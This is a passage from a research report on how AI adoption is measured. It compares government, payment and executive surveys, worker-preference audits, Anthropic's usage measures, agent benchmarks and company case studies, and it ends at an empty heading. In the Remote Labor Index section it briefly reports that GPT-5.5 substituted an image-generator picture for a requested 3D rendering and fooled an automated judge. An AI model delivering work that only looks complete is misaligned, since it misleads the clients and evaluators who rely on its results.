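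## Surveys and payment records of AI adoption

About a quarter of American firms were using AI in late 2026, according to the government's count. More than half of firms pay for it according to one payments company's records, and surveys of executives give even higher figures. Much of the gap between these figures comes from differences in which firms the sources cover, how they define use and how long a period they look at, not from how fast AI is spreading.

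### The government's count of firms

The broadest source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six groups, each of which reports every 12 weeks (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025). Response counts in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve comparison of three surveys, suggest that only about 20,000 of the 200,000 businesses in a group typically answer.

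The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment*. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a builder who used a chatbot to write emails could reasonably have answered no. That month the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped to about 18%.

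The jump came from the wording, so joining the two series into one curve would be misleading. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* explains that a government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November, so there is no reading from just before the change. Allen found that the new wording raised measured adoption by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, presumably because a factory is more likely to use AI in its office than on its production line.

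Adoption has risen steadily under the broader question. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for the survey that closed on 3 May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that republishes the Bureau's numbers, gives the latest figure, 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November.

The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) wondered whether the new name would affect the answers. So far it seems to have made little difference. The last survey with the old name gave 24.6%, and the first two with the new name gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

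Willison also averaged the six surveys up to 4 October by size of firm:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Large firms are the most likely to use AI, but firms with fewer than 5 employees are slightly more likely to use it than those with 5 to 19. Firm age may explain this, since Allen cites research showing that younger firms, which are often small, are active users of AI. Large firms also have more ways to count as users, because use in one department is enough.

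### Payments and executives' answers

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists Ramp's adoption rate for September 2026 as 55.9%, from a sample of more than 85,000 American businesses. The rate rose to 56.8% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026).

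This is more than double the Census figure, although Ramp's method should miss some users. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the method leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Ramp's customers are unusual, since a business with two employees has less need of a service for managing company spending. A payment also doesn't prove use, because a subscription that renews automatically counts every month even if nobody uses it.

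*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of executives. Senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The paper reports that 69% of firms use AI. More than two thirds of the executives use it themselves, but for an average of just 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years, though they expected larger effects in the next three.

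The consultancy McKinsey found still higher adoption in May and June 2026, when nearly nine in ten of its 1,719 survey respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. Benaich notes that 36% of the respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the result is weak evidence of adoption at the typical firm.

### Counts of people

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey individuals instead of firms, questioning Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. The share who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 2026). The share of employed adults who use it in their job rose from 33.3% to 45.2% (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026).

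*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) compares generative AI with the personal computer and the internet, measuring each from its first mass-market product. It concludes that adoption at work has been faster than the PC's, and that overall adoption has outpaced both earlier technologies by a wider margin. An earlier version by Bick, Blandin and Deming said only that work adoption was "as fast as" the PC's. Between the two versions, the estimated share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week rose from 23% to 27%.

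The comparison is fair for first use, but most people could try ChatGPT on a device they already owned, so the PC's slower start doesn't show that people wanted PCs less than ChatGPT.

Another survey, SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), found in May 2026 that 65% of American adults had used an AI platform in the past week. That is higher than the 61.8% above, although it covers a single week and includes people over 64. SSRS tracks use of particular platforms, including Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, and a list of names may remind people of tools they wouldn't think of if asked about "generative AI".

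Companies' own user counts for ChatGPT and Gemini are harder to compare with these surveys. They cover the whole world, may count a person with two accounts twice, and depend on the period chosen. Someone who opens an app once every four weeks appears in every monthly count but in only a quarter of the weekly ones.

### Why 18% and 78% can describe the same economy

Most of the figures in this table come from Allen, who compared surveys from the end of 2025. The two figures from executives come from the American part of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. The employment-weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper.

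| Measure, around the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks (Census) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| Firms that use language models according to executives, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Firms that use any AI according to executives, weighted by employment | 78% |

Weighting by employment makes a firm with 1,000 employees count a hundred times as much as a firm with 10. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910. Only the big firm uses AI, and 40% of its staff use it. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 91% of workers are at a firm that has adopted it, and 36% of workers use it. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of firms but have 56% of the employees.

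Allen thinks such differences explain much of the 60-percentage-point gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives'. But weighting by employment raises the Bureau's figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the gap, so something else must account for most of the remaining 46.

Different definitions of AI don't fully explain the gap between the executives' figure of 78% and the Census figure of 18%. The executives' figure falls to 54% when it covers only language models, but the Census question also gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so the two definitions were similar. About 10% or 11% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI, but leaving them out would raise the Census figure only to about 20%.

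That leaves differences in how people answer. Respondents who remember the Bureau's older, narrower question may still mention only substantial uses, while senior executives may feel some pressure to say their firm uses AI. Allen raises both possibilities but can't measure either. He recommends using the Census figure for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the survey of individuals for the share of workers who use it. He treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

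### How much adopters use AI

Measured in percentage points, adoption of generative AI at work has grown faster than reliance on it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours in which it helped rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and workers' own estimates of the time they saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours.

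Dividing assisted hours by weekly users gives a rough measure of how heavily each person uses AI. If users work 40 hours a week on average, AI assisted the average user for about 5.8 hours a week at the start and 6.4 hours at the end. About three quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users and the rest from heavier use. The slight rise in average use is compatible with the threshold model because the systems improved over the same period.

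Use within firms is also limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of adopters in the Census study used AI in three or fewer business functions. Tabarrok reports from the same round of questions that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business to use AI. Only 15% had trained existing staff, and another 15% had built new ways of working.

A small group of firms uses AI far more than the rest. In October 2026 the top 1% of businesses in Ramp's data spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month, while the median firm spent $16.32. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers, and that they are mostly technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital. If one of these firms doubled its spending and 500 median firms of the same size cancelled their subscriptions, total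 spending would rise while the number of adopters fell.

The timing of AI use helps show whether people or autonomous agents start it. If agents worked around the clock on their own, Sunday would have about a seventh of the week's use, or 14%. Developers charge for use by the token, a chunk of text that is often part of a word. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share of the tokens businesses used fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

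This is reasonable but limited evidence that the amount of business use depends on people with work to do. A customer-service agent that runs without supervision would also be busiest on weekdays if customers call then. Autonomous use may also be growing, but more slowly than other use. If total token use rose by more than about 56% between the two periods, Sunday use rose too.

### AI that arrives by default

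People who search the web may get AI-written answers they didn't ask for. Brennan, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that many consumers use AI mainly because they can't avoid it. She says AI firms have invested so much money that they have a reason to put AI everywhere, whether or not customers want it.

A Census Bureau household survey from June 2025 provides some support for this. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, but only 21.6% felt they controlled when they were using it. Only 13.8% of those who reported using AI trusted the information it gave them.

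Adoption figures treat this kind of use inconsistently. Ramp leaves out AI bundled into other products unless the firm pays an AI company separately. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* explains that the Census Bureau's broader question includes bundled AI, so a firm can become an adopter when its accounting software adds an AI feature. In surveys of individuals, the count depends on whether respondents consider reading an AI summary above their search results to be using AI.

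Employers can also push AI on their staff. In the spring of 2026 some technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", so some of that spring's usage was probably for show. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May and that firms began steering staff towards cheaper models.

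Repeat use and payment are the main evidence against the claim that demand for AI is missing. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI in their job, and almost nine in ten of those users (39.2% of employed adults) had done so in the past week. Daily use was much less common. Allen reports that 12% of workers used it every day in November 2025, compared with 41% who used it at all.

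The payments company Stripe tracks payments to nearly 20,000 businesses whose main product depends on AI. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) reports that these payments rose by 103% in the year to 8 November 2026, compared with 33% for other online software businesses. For the median AI business, they rose by 41%. Growth slowed to an annual rate of about 80% in the last 13 weeks of that year, from 140% a few months earlier.

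Payment is stronger evidence of demand than a count of users, because it shows that somebody thought the product was worth its price. Brennan's criticism remains plausible for search engines and helplines, where the consumer neither chooses nor pays. It is much less plausible for the firms that provide most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, because they could cut their spending at any time. The top 1% of firms cut theirs by almost 10% in August, probably in part because of the summer holidays, but by October they were spending more than before.

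### Prices fell while volumes rose

Under the price and quantity test described earlier, supply must have increased if use rises while the price falls. Business use of AI fits this pattern in 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price Ramp customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, while volume rose. By Kharazian's November update, the price had fallen another 21% in a month.

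Spending on tokens barely changed in October, rising by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. If the price fell by 21% over about the same period, volume must have risen by roughly 28%. Buyers may have responded to each 1% price cut by using about 1% more, or they may have responded less but also found new uses for AI that month, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from lower prices.

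Part of the fall in price came from customers switching to cheaper models. Between early August and September, frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45%. If a frontier model cost $2 per million tokens and a standard one cost $0.40, that shift would lower the average price from $1.25 to $1.12, or about 10%, without either developer cutting prices. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for all staff because those models performed well enough.

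The rest came from price cuts, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These may reflect better technology, but competition between developers can also lower prices without any technical advance. Roytburg reports that from the start of August to early September, OpenAI's average price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22%, as OpenAI won a growing share of tokens. Vested Finance's *Cheap tokens, costly chips and a missing AI payoff*, a commentary for investors, says that chips stayed expensive while tokens got cheaper. If so, developers may have been accepting lower profits or selling below cost, and the low prices might not last.

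Given the falling prices, standard models were probably not short of computing power in the second half of 2026. A general shortage should have pushed prices up or at least prevented deep cuts. The largest models might still have been short of capacity, because the average price can fall while developers ration their best models. If developers did ration them, Ramp's volumes understate demand for frontier capability.

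There is therefore a good case that technology push caused much of the growth in volume in 2026, in the sense that AI became cheaper. This is a less impressive kind of push than capability forecasters usually have in mind, because many businesses responded by buying more of a model that was good enough rather than moving to the best one available.

### Adoption after a model release

If use follows capability closely, adoption should jump after a major release. The FRED Blog describes one such jump in the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI, in the months after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, followed by a steady rise.

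No later release coincided with an unusually large rise in the broad series. The Census figure rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, while developers released several new frontier models, but never by more than 1.1 percentage points from one survey to the next. The share of individuals who use generative AI has risen every quarter since 2024, by between 1.4 and 3.9 points. The two largest rises both came in second quarters, which might be chance.

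In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg finds that growth in the older Census series rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. His method searches for the date that best fits the data, so it will tend to find a turning point even in a curve that bends gradually. He calls the result exploratory.

Firms also seem to predict their own AI adoption well. Around the end of 2025, 22% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and in July 2026 the Census figure for actual use was between 21% and 22%. According to Allen, a similar forecast had come true in the first half of 2025. Such accuracy would be very unlikely if adoption had depended on surprises from developers, although errors by individual firms may have cancelled out.

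Data on particular models are a sharper test. When Anthropic's Fable 5 came out, it was the most capable model on the market and cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that a month later Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, while Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. The sample leaned towards technology firms, so uptake elsewhere was probably lower.

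The capability forecast does badly here if it is based only on test results, but the threshold model fits this case. A firm already using a good model gains only the difference between that model and the new one, and for many tasks the difference wasn't worth double the price. Jev, a cheaper model that TypeSafe AI designed to do particular business tasks with few tokens, did better, reaching 1% of Ramp's customers within a month, as Kharazian (2026) reports in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*.

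A smooth adoption curve doesn't rule out technology push, though. Developers release improved models every few weeks, and firms take different lengths of time to test and approve them. Suppose each release eventually leads 1% of firms to adopt AI, after delays ranging from one month to a year. With a release every month, adoption would climb steadily even though every new adopter was responding to a particular model.

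### Why firms adopted when they did

Comparing industries doesn't separate push from pull either. According to the Census Bureau, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI in the spring of 2026, compared with about 14% in retail. Push predicts this difference because language models are good at writing text and code, which information firms produce. But pull predicts it too, since information firms had large budgets for text and code before language models existed.

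Firms' descriptions of what AI does for them are more informative. Tabarrok reports that 44% of adopters said it enhanced work an employee already did, 10% said it took over such work, and 11% said it did something nobody at the firm had been doing. Adopters therefore applied AI to existing work more often than to new work, but a forecaster who had listed only the tasks firms were already doing would have missed these new uses. Even where the work already existed, a new capability may explain why the firm adopted AI when it did.

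The Bureau also asks businesses that don't use AI why they don't. Their answers could help distinguish firms that see no use for AI from firms that have a use for it but find integration too expensive. However, these stated reasons may be no more reliable than executives' memories of where an innovation began.

An interruption to supply would be a better test. The US government briefly blocked the release of Fable 5 for reasons unrelated to business demand. If firms that later bought Fable 5 slowed their AI spending during the block and caught up afterwards, lack of access to the model must have been holding them back. If their spending stayed on its earlier path, older models were probably meeting most of their needs. Ramp's daily records of token use by firm and model are detailed enough to make this comparison, but the monthly share of adopters is not.

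## What AI can do, what workers want and where companies use it

Adoption records show what people did with AI, but not what else it could have done for them or what they would have preferred to hand over to it. Since 2025 several research groups have measured capability, workers' preferences and use separately. Some ask specialists or run test projects to find out what AI can do. Others ask workers what they want it to do, or study chatbot records and interview companies to see where people use it. Much of this work looks at individual tasks, so it can show more than a national adoption rate about whether use follows capability or need.

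### Rating the same tasks twice

The most direct comparison of wants with capability comes from Stanford University. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 workers which parts of their own jobs they would hand to AI, and asked 52 AI specialists whether AI could do them. (An AI agent is a system that carries out work in several steps, using software tools as it goes.)

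The tasks came from O*NET, a US government database that lists the typical duties of each occupation. The researchers kept duties that people do on a computer at least once a month and dropped occupations with fewer than ten respondents, which left 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For example, one task for credit analysts is judging the risk of a loan from financial statements. Between January and May 2025, workers rated tasks they knew from their own jobs. They first considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job. Then they imagined an AI system that could do the task completely and rated how much they wanted it to do so, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). At least two specialists rated existing AI's ability to do each task.

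Workers leaned towards automating 46.1% of the tasks, giving them an average rating above 3. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Enthusiasm was lowest in arts, design and media, where 17.1% of tasks scored above 3. Some people in those jobs welcomed help with project management but did not want AI to create content.

On average, workers' wishes were mild for most tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6% averaged 2 or less. An average near 3 could mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that half the workers are keen and half are opposed. The difference matters for a forecast because the keen half might adopt a product right away.

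Workers' wishes were also only weakly related to what AI could do. The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both ratings put the tasks in the same order. Shao and colleagues therefore divided the tasks into four zones. The last two columns of the table add what the capability and needs forecasts would each predict.

| Zone | Workers' wish | AI capability | Capability forecast | Needs forecast |
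|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green light" | High | High | Heavy use | Heavy use |
| "Red light" | Low | High | Heavy use | Little use |
| "R&D opportunity" | High | Low | Little use until AI improves | Little use yet, but developers work on it |
| "Low priority" | Low | Low | Little use until AI improves | Little use |

The two forecasts disagree most about the red-light zone, where AI can do the task but workers don't want it to. Workers give up nothing when they rate a task, so their ratings measure need rather than demand, and often someone else buys the tool. If a call centre's manager installs an automated helpline, low ratings from staff won't prevent its use. The ratings should predict use better where employees decide for themselves whether to use the tool.

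Workers also said how much human involvement they wanted in each task. For 47.5% of tasks, they wanted more than the specialists thought necessary. An equal partnership between person and AI was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. This suggests that workers who have a choice may use AI as an assistant even for tasks it could do alone.

The audit has several weaknesses as a guide to demand. Shao and colleagues recruited workers through two online job platforms and LinkedIn, so the sample may over-represent people who are comfortable with technology. The specialists agreed with one another only moderately. Because the task list covers work that people already do, the audit could not have revealed uses that nobody had thought of.

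### Where start-ups and chatbot users went

Shao and colleagues then looked at where start-ups were working. They used a language model to match descriptions of companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in very young firms, to the tasks in the audit. A company could match several tasks. Of all the matches, 41.0% fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, where workers had little desire for automation. Shao and colleagues call this a critical mismatch.

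A fairer reading of the figure is that workers' wishes had little influence on start-ups in either direction. Workers gave 53.9% of the tasks an average rating of 3 or lower. If those are the tasks in the two low-desire zones, start-ups chose them less often than they would have by picking tasks at random. The average number of companies per task also did not differ significantly between the four zones.

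Start-ups clustered instead around software development and business analysis, work that founders often know. The number of start-ups doesn't show where the money went, since a company that raised $100 million counts the same as one that raised $500,000.

Research on AI agents matched workers' wishes somewhat better. Papers were more concentrated in the R&D opportunity zone, where workers want help that AI can't yet give. But most papers dealt with computing. More than 1,100 matched a single duty of computer scientists, which suggests that many researchers were working on their own problems.

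In the audit, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that early users were unusual and that much of the need had not yet turned into use. That is plausible, but the figure should be compared with the share of workers in those occupations. If the ten occupations employed 1% of the people who could use Claude at work, 1.26% would be more than their share.

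Claude usage has since become slightly less concentrated on a few tasks. According to Anthropic (2026), the ten most common tasks' share of conversations fell from 24% in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. Computing and mathematical tasks still made up 35%.

### The gap between 94% and 33%

In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure", which compares what language models could do in each occupation with what people use Claude for. In computing and mathematical jobs, models could in theory help with 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. The two figures measure different things, although people often quote the gap between them as a measure of unused capability.

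The 94% comes from ratings published in 2023 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could let a person do a task at least twice as fast. A task scored 1 if the model alone was enough, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

To calculate the 33%, Anthropic searched Claude's records for the same tasks. It counted a feasible task as covered if it found enough work-related use. Tasks that Claude did automatically received full weight, and tasks that a person and Claude worked on together received half. Anthropic then averaged the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time they take, and averaged the occupations, weighted by employment.

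Suppose an occupation has ten tasks that take equal time. A language model could speed up nine of them, and people use Claude for six, automating two and working with it on four. Observed exposure counts those four at half weight, so it is (2 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 40%. The published figures would be 90% for feasible tasks and 40% for observed exposure. People use Claude for two-thirds of the feasible tasks, but a reader comparing these figures could conclude that they use it for less than half. Even if people worked with Claude on all nine, observed exposure would be only 45%.

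The measure can also make AI use look more widespread than it is. A task counts as covered if it appears often enough in Claude's usage records, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI. Observed exposure of 33% therefore doesn't mean AI does a third of the work. For individual occupations, the figure ranges from 75% for computer programmers to zero for cooks, lifeguards and others who together make up 30% of workers.

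Claude's usage records omit the use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, so total AI use must be higher than Anthropic can see. The feasibility ratings are also out of date because they describe the models of early 2023. Since then, models have become more capable and use has grown, so the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for could now be wider or narrower.

Feasibility ratings also leave out most of what it takes to deploy a system. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Anthropic suggests that legal limits, special software and the need for human review may delay tasks like this one. How often the system succeeds also matters. In its January 2026 report on Claude's use, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Accounting for success rates changed which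 jobs looked most exposed.

Anthropic's data on Claude use partly support the capability forecast, since 97% of the observed use was for tasks rated feasible in 2023. Capability ratings therefore seem to predict the limits of use quite well, but they explain much less about which feasible tasks people choose to use AI for.

In a June follow-up, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude, but it did not publish a new figure to replace the 33%. Respondents thought AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggested for their occupations. This is unsurprising, because the survey asked what AI could do on its own, not what respondents had asked it to do, and left out people who seldom used Claude. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Respondents' hopes nevertheless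 resembled those of the workers in the Stanford audit. Just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs, and a similar share wanted to work with it on something meaningful.

For robots, the gap between capability and use has a simpler cause, which is price. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They cost less than human workers for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. In the threshold model, the high price of robots cancels out their high capability. A subscription to a language model costs far less than a robot, so integration costs are a more likely obstacle to its use.

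### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

Expert ratings go out of date quickly because AI capability is rising fast. The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy et al., October 2025) is a more recent measure. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent passes only if its work is at least as good.

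The *Remote Labor Index* contains 240 projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's page on the index. The average project took a professional about 25 hours and cost the client roughly $580.

| Date | Best result so far | Share of projects | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
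| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for the same model. The latest score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also reports scores of about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

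Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until the result was good enough or the money ran out. A company could build something similar, but one that only gives its staff a chat window gets much less capability than the index measures.

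The cost per successful project has probably fallen a great deal. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every attempt used the full amount and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable project would cost about $950, well above the professional's average fee. With the same spending and a 41.3% success rate, it would cost about $360. This comparison is rough because the projects that AI completes may be cheaper than average and the client still has to check which results are acceptable.

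Checking an AI agent's work can be difficult, both for researchers and for clients who hire one. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, where its pass rate was about right. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model the client wanted. Someone had to open the 3D file to notice.

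A high score on the index also wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task is and who has the information they need.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on work closer to that description. They used tasks from their own research organisation's regular work, such as planning research projects, and the AI had to gather context for itself. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A report that meets two thirds of the criteria may still need an employee to fix it, so this score is not the share of tasks the models finished.

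The Stanford specialists made their ratings in the first half of 2025, before the best agent scored 2.5% on the index. Many of the tasks they thought too hard for AI have probably become feasible since then. A researcher could test the two forecasts by comparing AI use on two groups of these newly feasible tasks, those that workers wanted to hand over and those they did not. If 30% of workers regularly use AI for the first group and 28% for the second, for example, that would favour the capability forecast. If the figures are 30% and 5%, workers' wishes would be a much better guide. The comparison would work best for tasks where workers choose their own tools.

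### The projects that companies kept

Records of individual tasks don't show why an organisation keeps one AI system and drops another. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws on dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025. Most of the companies were large, established firms in healthcare, retail, finance or manufacturing. The most mature projects usually addressed a problem that the company had been trying to solve before generative AI arrived. They also tended to combine generative AI with other technology and have support from people who knew the work.

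Many companies began by trying everything rather than by starting with their problems, so this evidence for demand pull is weaker than it looks. At one large insurer, executives asked in April 2023 for an internal AI platform and wanted it ready by 1 May. Thousands of employees were soon using it after a ten-minute tutorial, and the data scientists who built it left them to discover what it was good for. Companies hurried partly because they feared new competitors and knew their staff were already using ChatGPT. For roughly the first year, they often judged a project by how many people used it. Finance departments then began asking what the projects earned.

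So technology push explains much of why the experiments began when they did, and existing problems may explain which ones survived. The second claim could still reflect hindsight, because most of the people interviewed were managers, who may remember any success as the answer to an old problem.

Earlier attempts to solve the problem are better evidence than a manager's description, and several of the MIT cases have them.

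| Project | Sign that the problem came first | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes of medical visits | A hospital network had tried sending recordings abroad for transcription | Scaled up |
| Answering shop employees' questions | A retailer already had an app for this, but it gave poor answers | Scaled up |
| Preparing applications for drug approval | The industry had already cut the time from as much as 12 months to about 6 | Nearly abandoned, then made ready for use |

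The companies' own selection of projects is harder to rule out as an explanation. The same insurer collected more than 300 ideas in 2023 and turned about 30 into working applications. It had asked for ideas that fitted the company's priorities, and a committee reviewed their likely financial effect. Suppose 270 of 300 ideas addressed an old problem, and the insurer chose 27 of them and 3 of the other 30. Then 90% of the chosen projects would address an old problem, even though the insurer chose one in ten from each group. Only a record of the rejected and abandoned projects could show whether starting from an old problem improved a project's chances.

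Addressing a long-standing problem isn't enough to make an AI project succeed. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb failed in its early attempts to speed up approval applications and was ready to drop the project. It succeeded only because a new internal programme gave teams help in two-week rounds.

Two features of the study make hindsight a less likely explanation. Armstrong and Shah began talking to many of the companies while the companies were still imagining what AI could do, so they described some of their problems before they had results. Armstrong and Shah also describe ideas with no clear link to a problem the manufacturers had, such as suppliers' suggestions for directing robots in ordinary language or generating designs from old drawings. But the manufacturers also doubted that generative AI could meet their quality standards, so the technology's limits may have mattered as much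 as the lack of a clear need.

The finding about old problems also covers only projects that the company itself chose. Armstrong and Shah describe two other kinds of use. Employees used general AI tools in their own ways, which companies found very hard to measure, and suppliers added AI features to software that companies already had. Both kinds of use could begin without anyone in the company first identifying a problem, so technology push may be stronger there than in the projects that managers discussed.

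### Visit notes and diagnosis

Medicine allows a closer comparison because hospitals have tried AI for both paperwork and medical judgment. After the COVID-19 pandemic, many doctors and nurses left their jobs because of burnout, and some blamed the paperwork. Doctors called the evening hours they spent on records and patients' messages "pajama time". Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, tried a tool that turns a recording of a visit into a draft note for the doctor to correct.

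The note-drafting tool addressed a burden that the network had already tried to relieve, and it fitted easily into the doctor's routine. Previously, medical staff abroad wrote a draft from the recording and the doctor reviewed it. The AI tool replaced the staff who wrote the draft and left the review much as it was, which kept the integration cost down. Armstrong and Shah list two healthcare uses as having scaled up, note-drafting and summarising patients' records when nurses change shifts.

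AI for diagnosis has a longer history, and scan-reading is its best-known use. Regulators have approved many scan-reading products. The number of approvals measures supply, since approval lets a company sell a product but doesn't require any hospital to use it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The products improved, but the number of radiologists grew.

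Armstrong and Shah found that the use of generative language models for diagnosis varied from doctor to doctor, and that hospitals were making no organised effort to expand it. Some hospitals had worked to integrate older AI systems that read scans, so the contrast with note-drafting is clearest for generative AI.

Note-drafting and diagnosis both address a real need, since missed cancers were a serious problem long before AI. The two uses differ more in who benefits and how much work remains. Suppose a doctor spends eight minutes writing each note but needs only three to correct a draft. With 20 patients a day, the tool saves 100 minutes, and the doctor gets home earlier. Suppose also that a radiologist takes five minutes to read a scan and must still read every scan in full. A system that marks suspicious areas might add a minute to each one. It may be worth more than the note-drafting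 tool if it catches tumours, but most of the benefit goes to patients, and the radiologist's day gets longer.

A forecaster should therefore expect faster uptake where the person who has to change their routine also gets the benefit. The medical cases are too few to establish this as a rule, and a hospital's decision to use a tool more widely does not show how much time it saves. Doctors might keep using a note-drafting tool because it lets them look at the patient instead of the screen, even if correcting the drafts takes as long as writing the notes themselves.

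### What raises use inside a company

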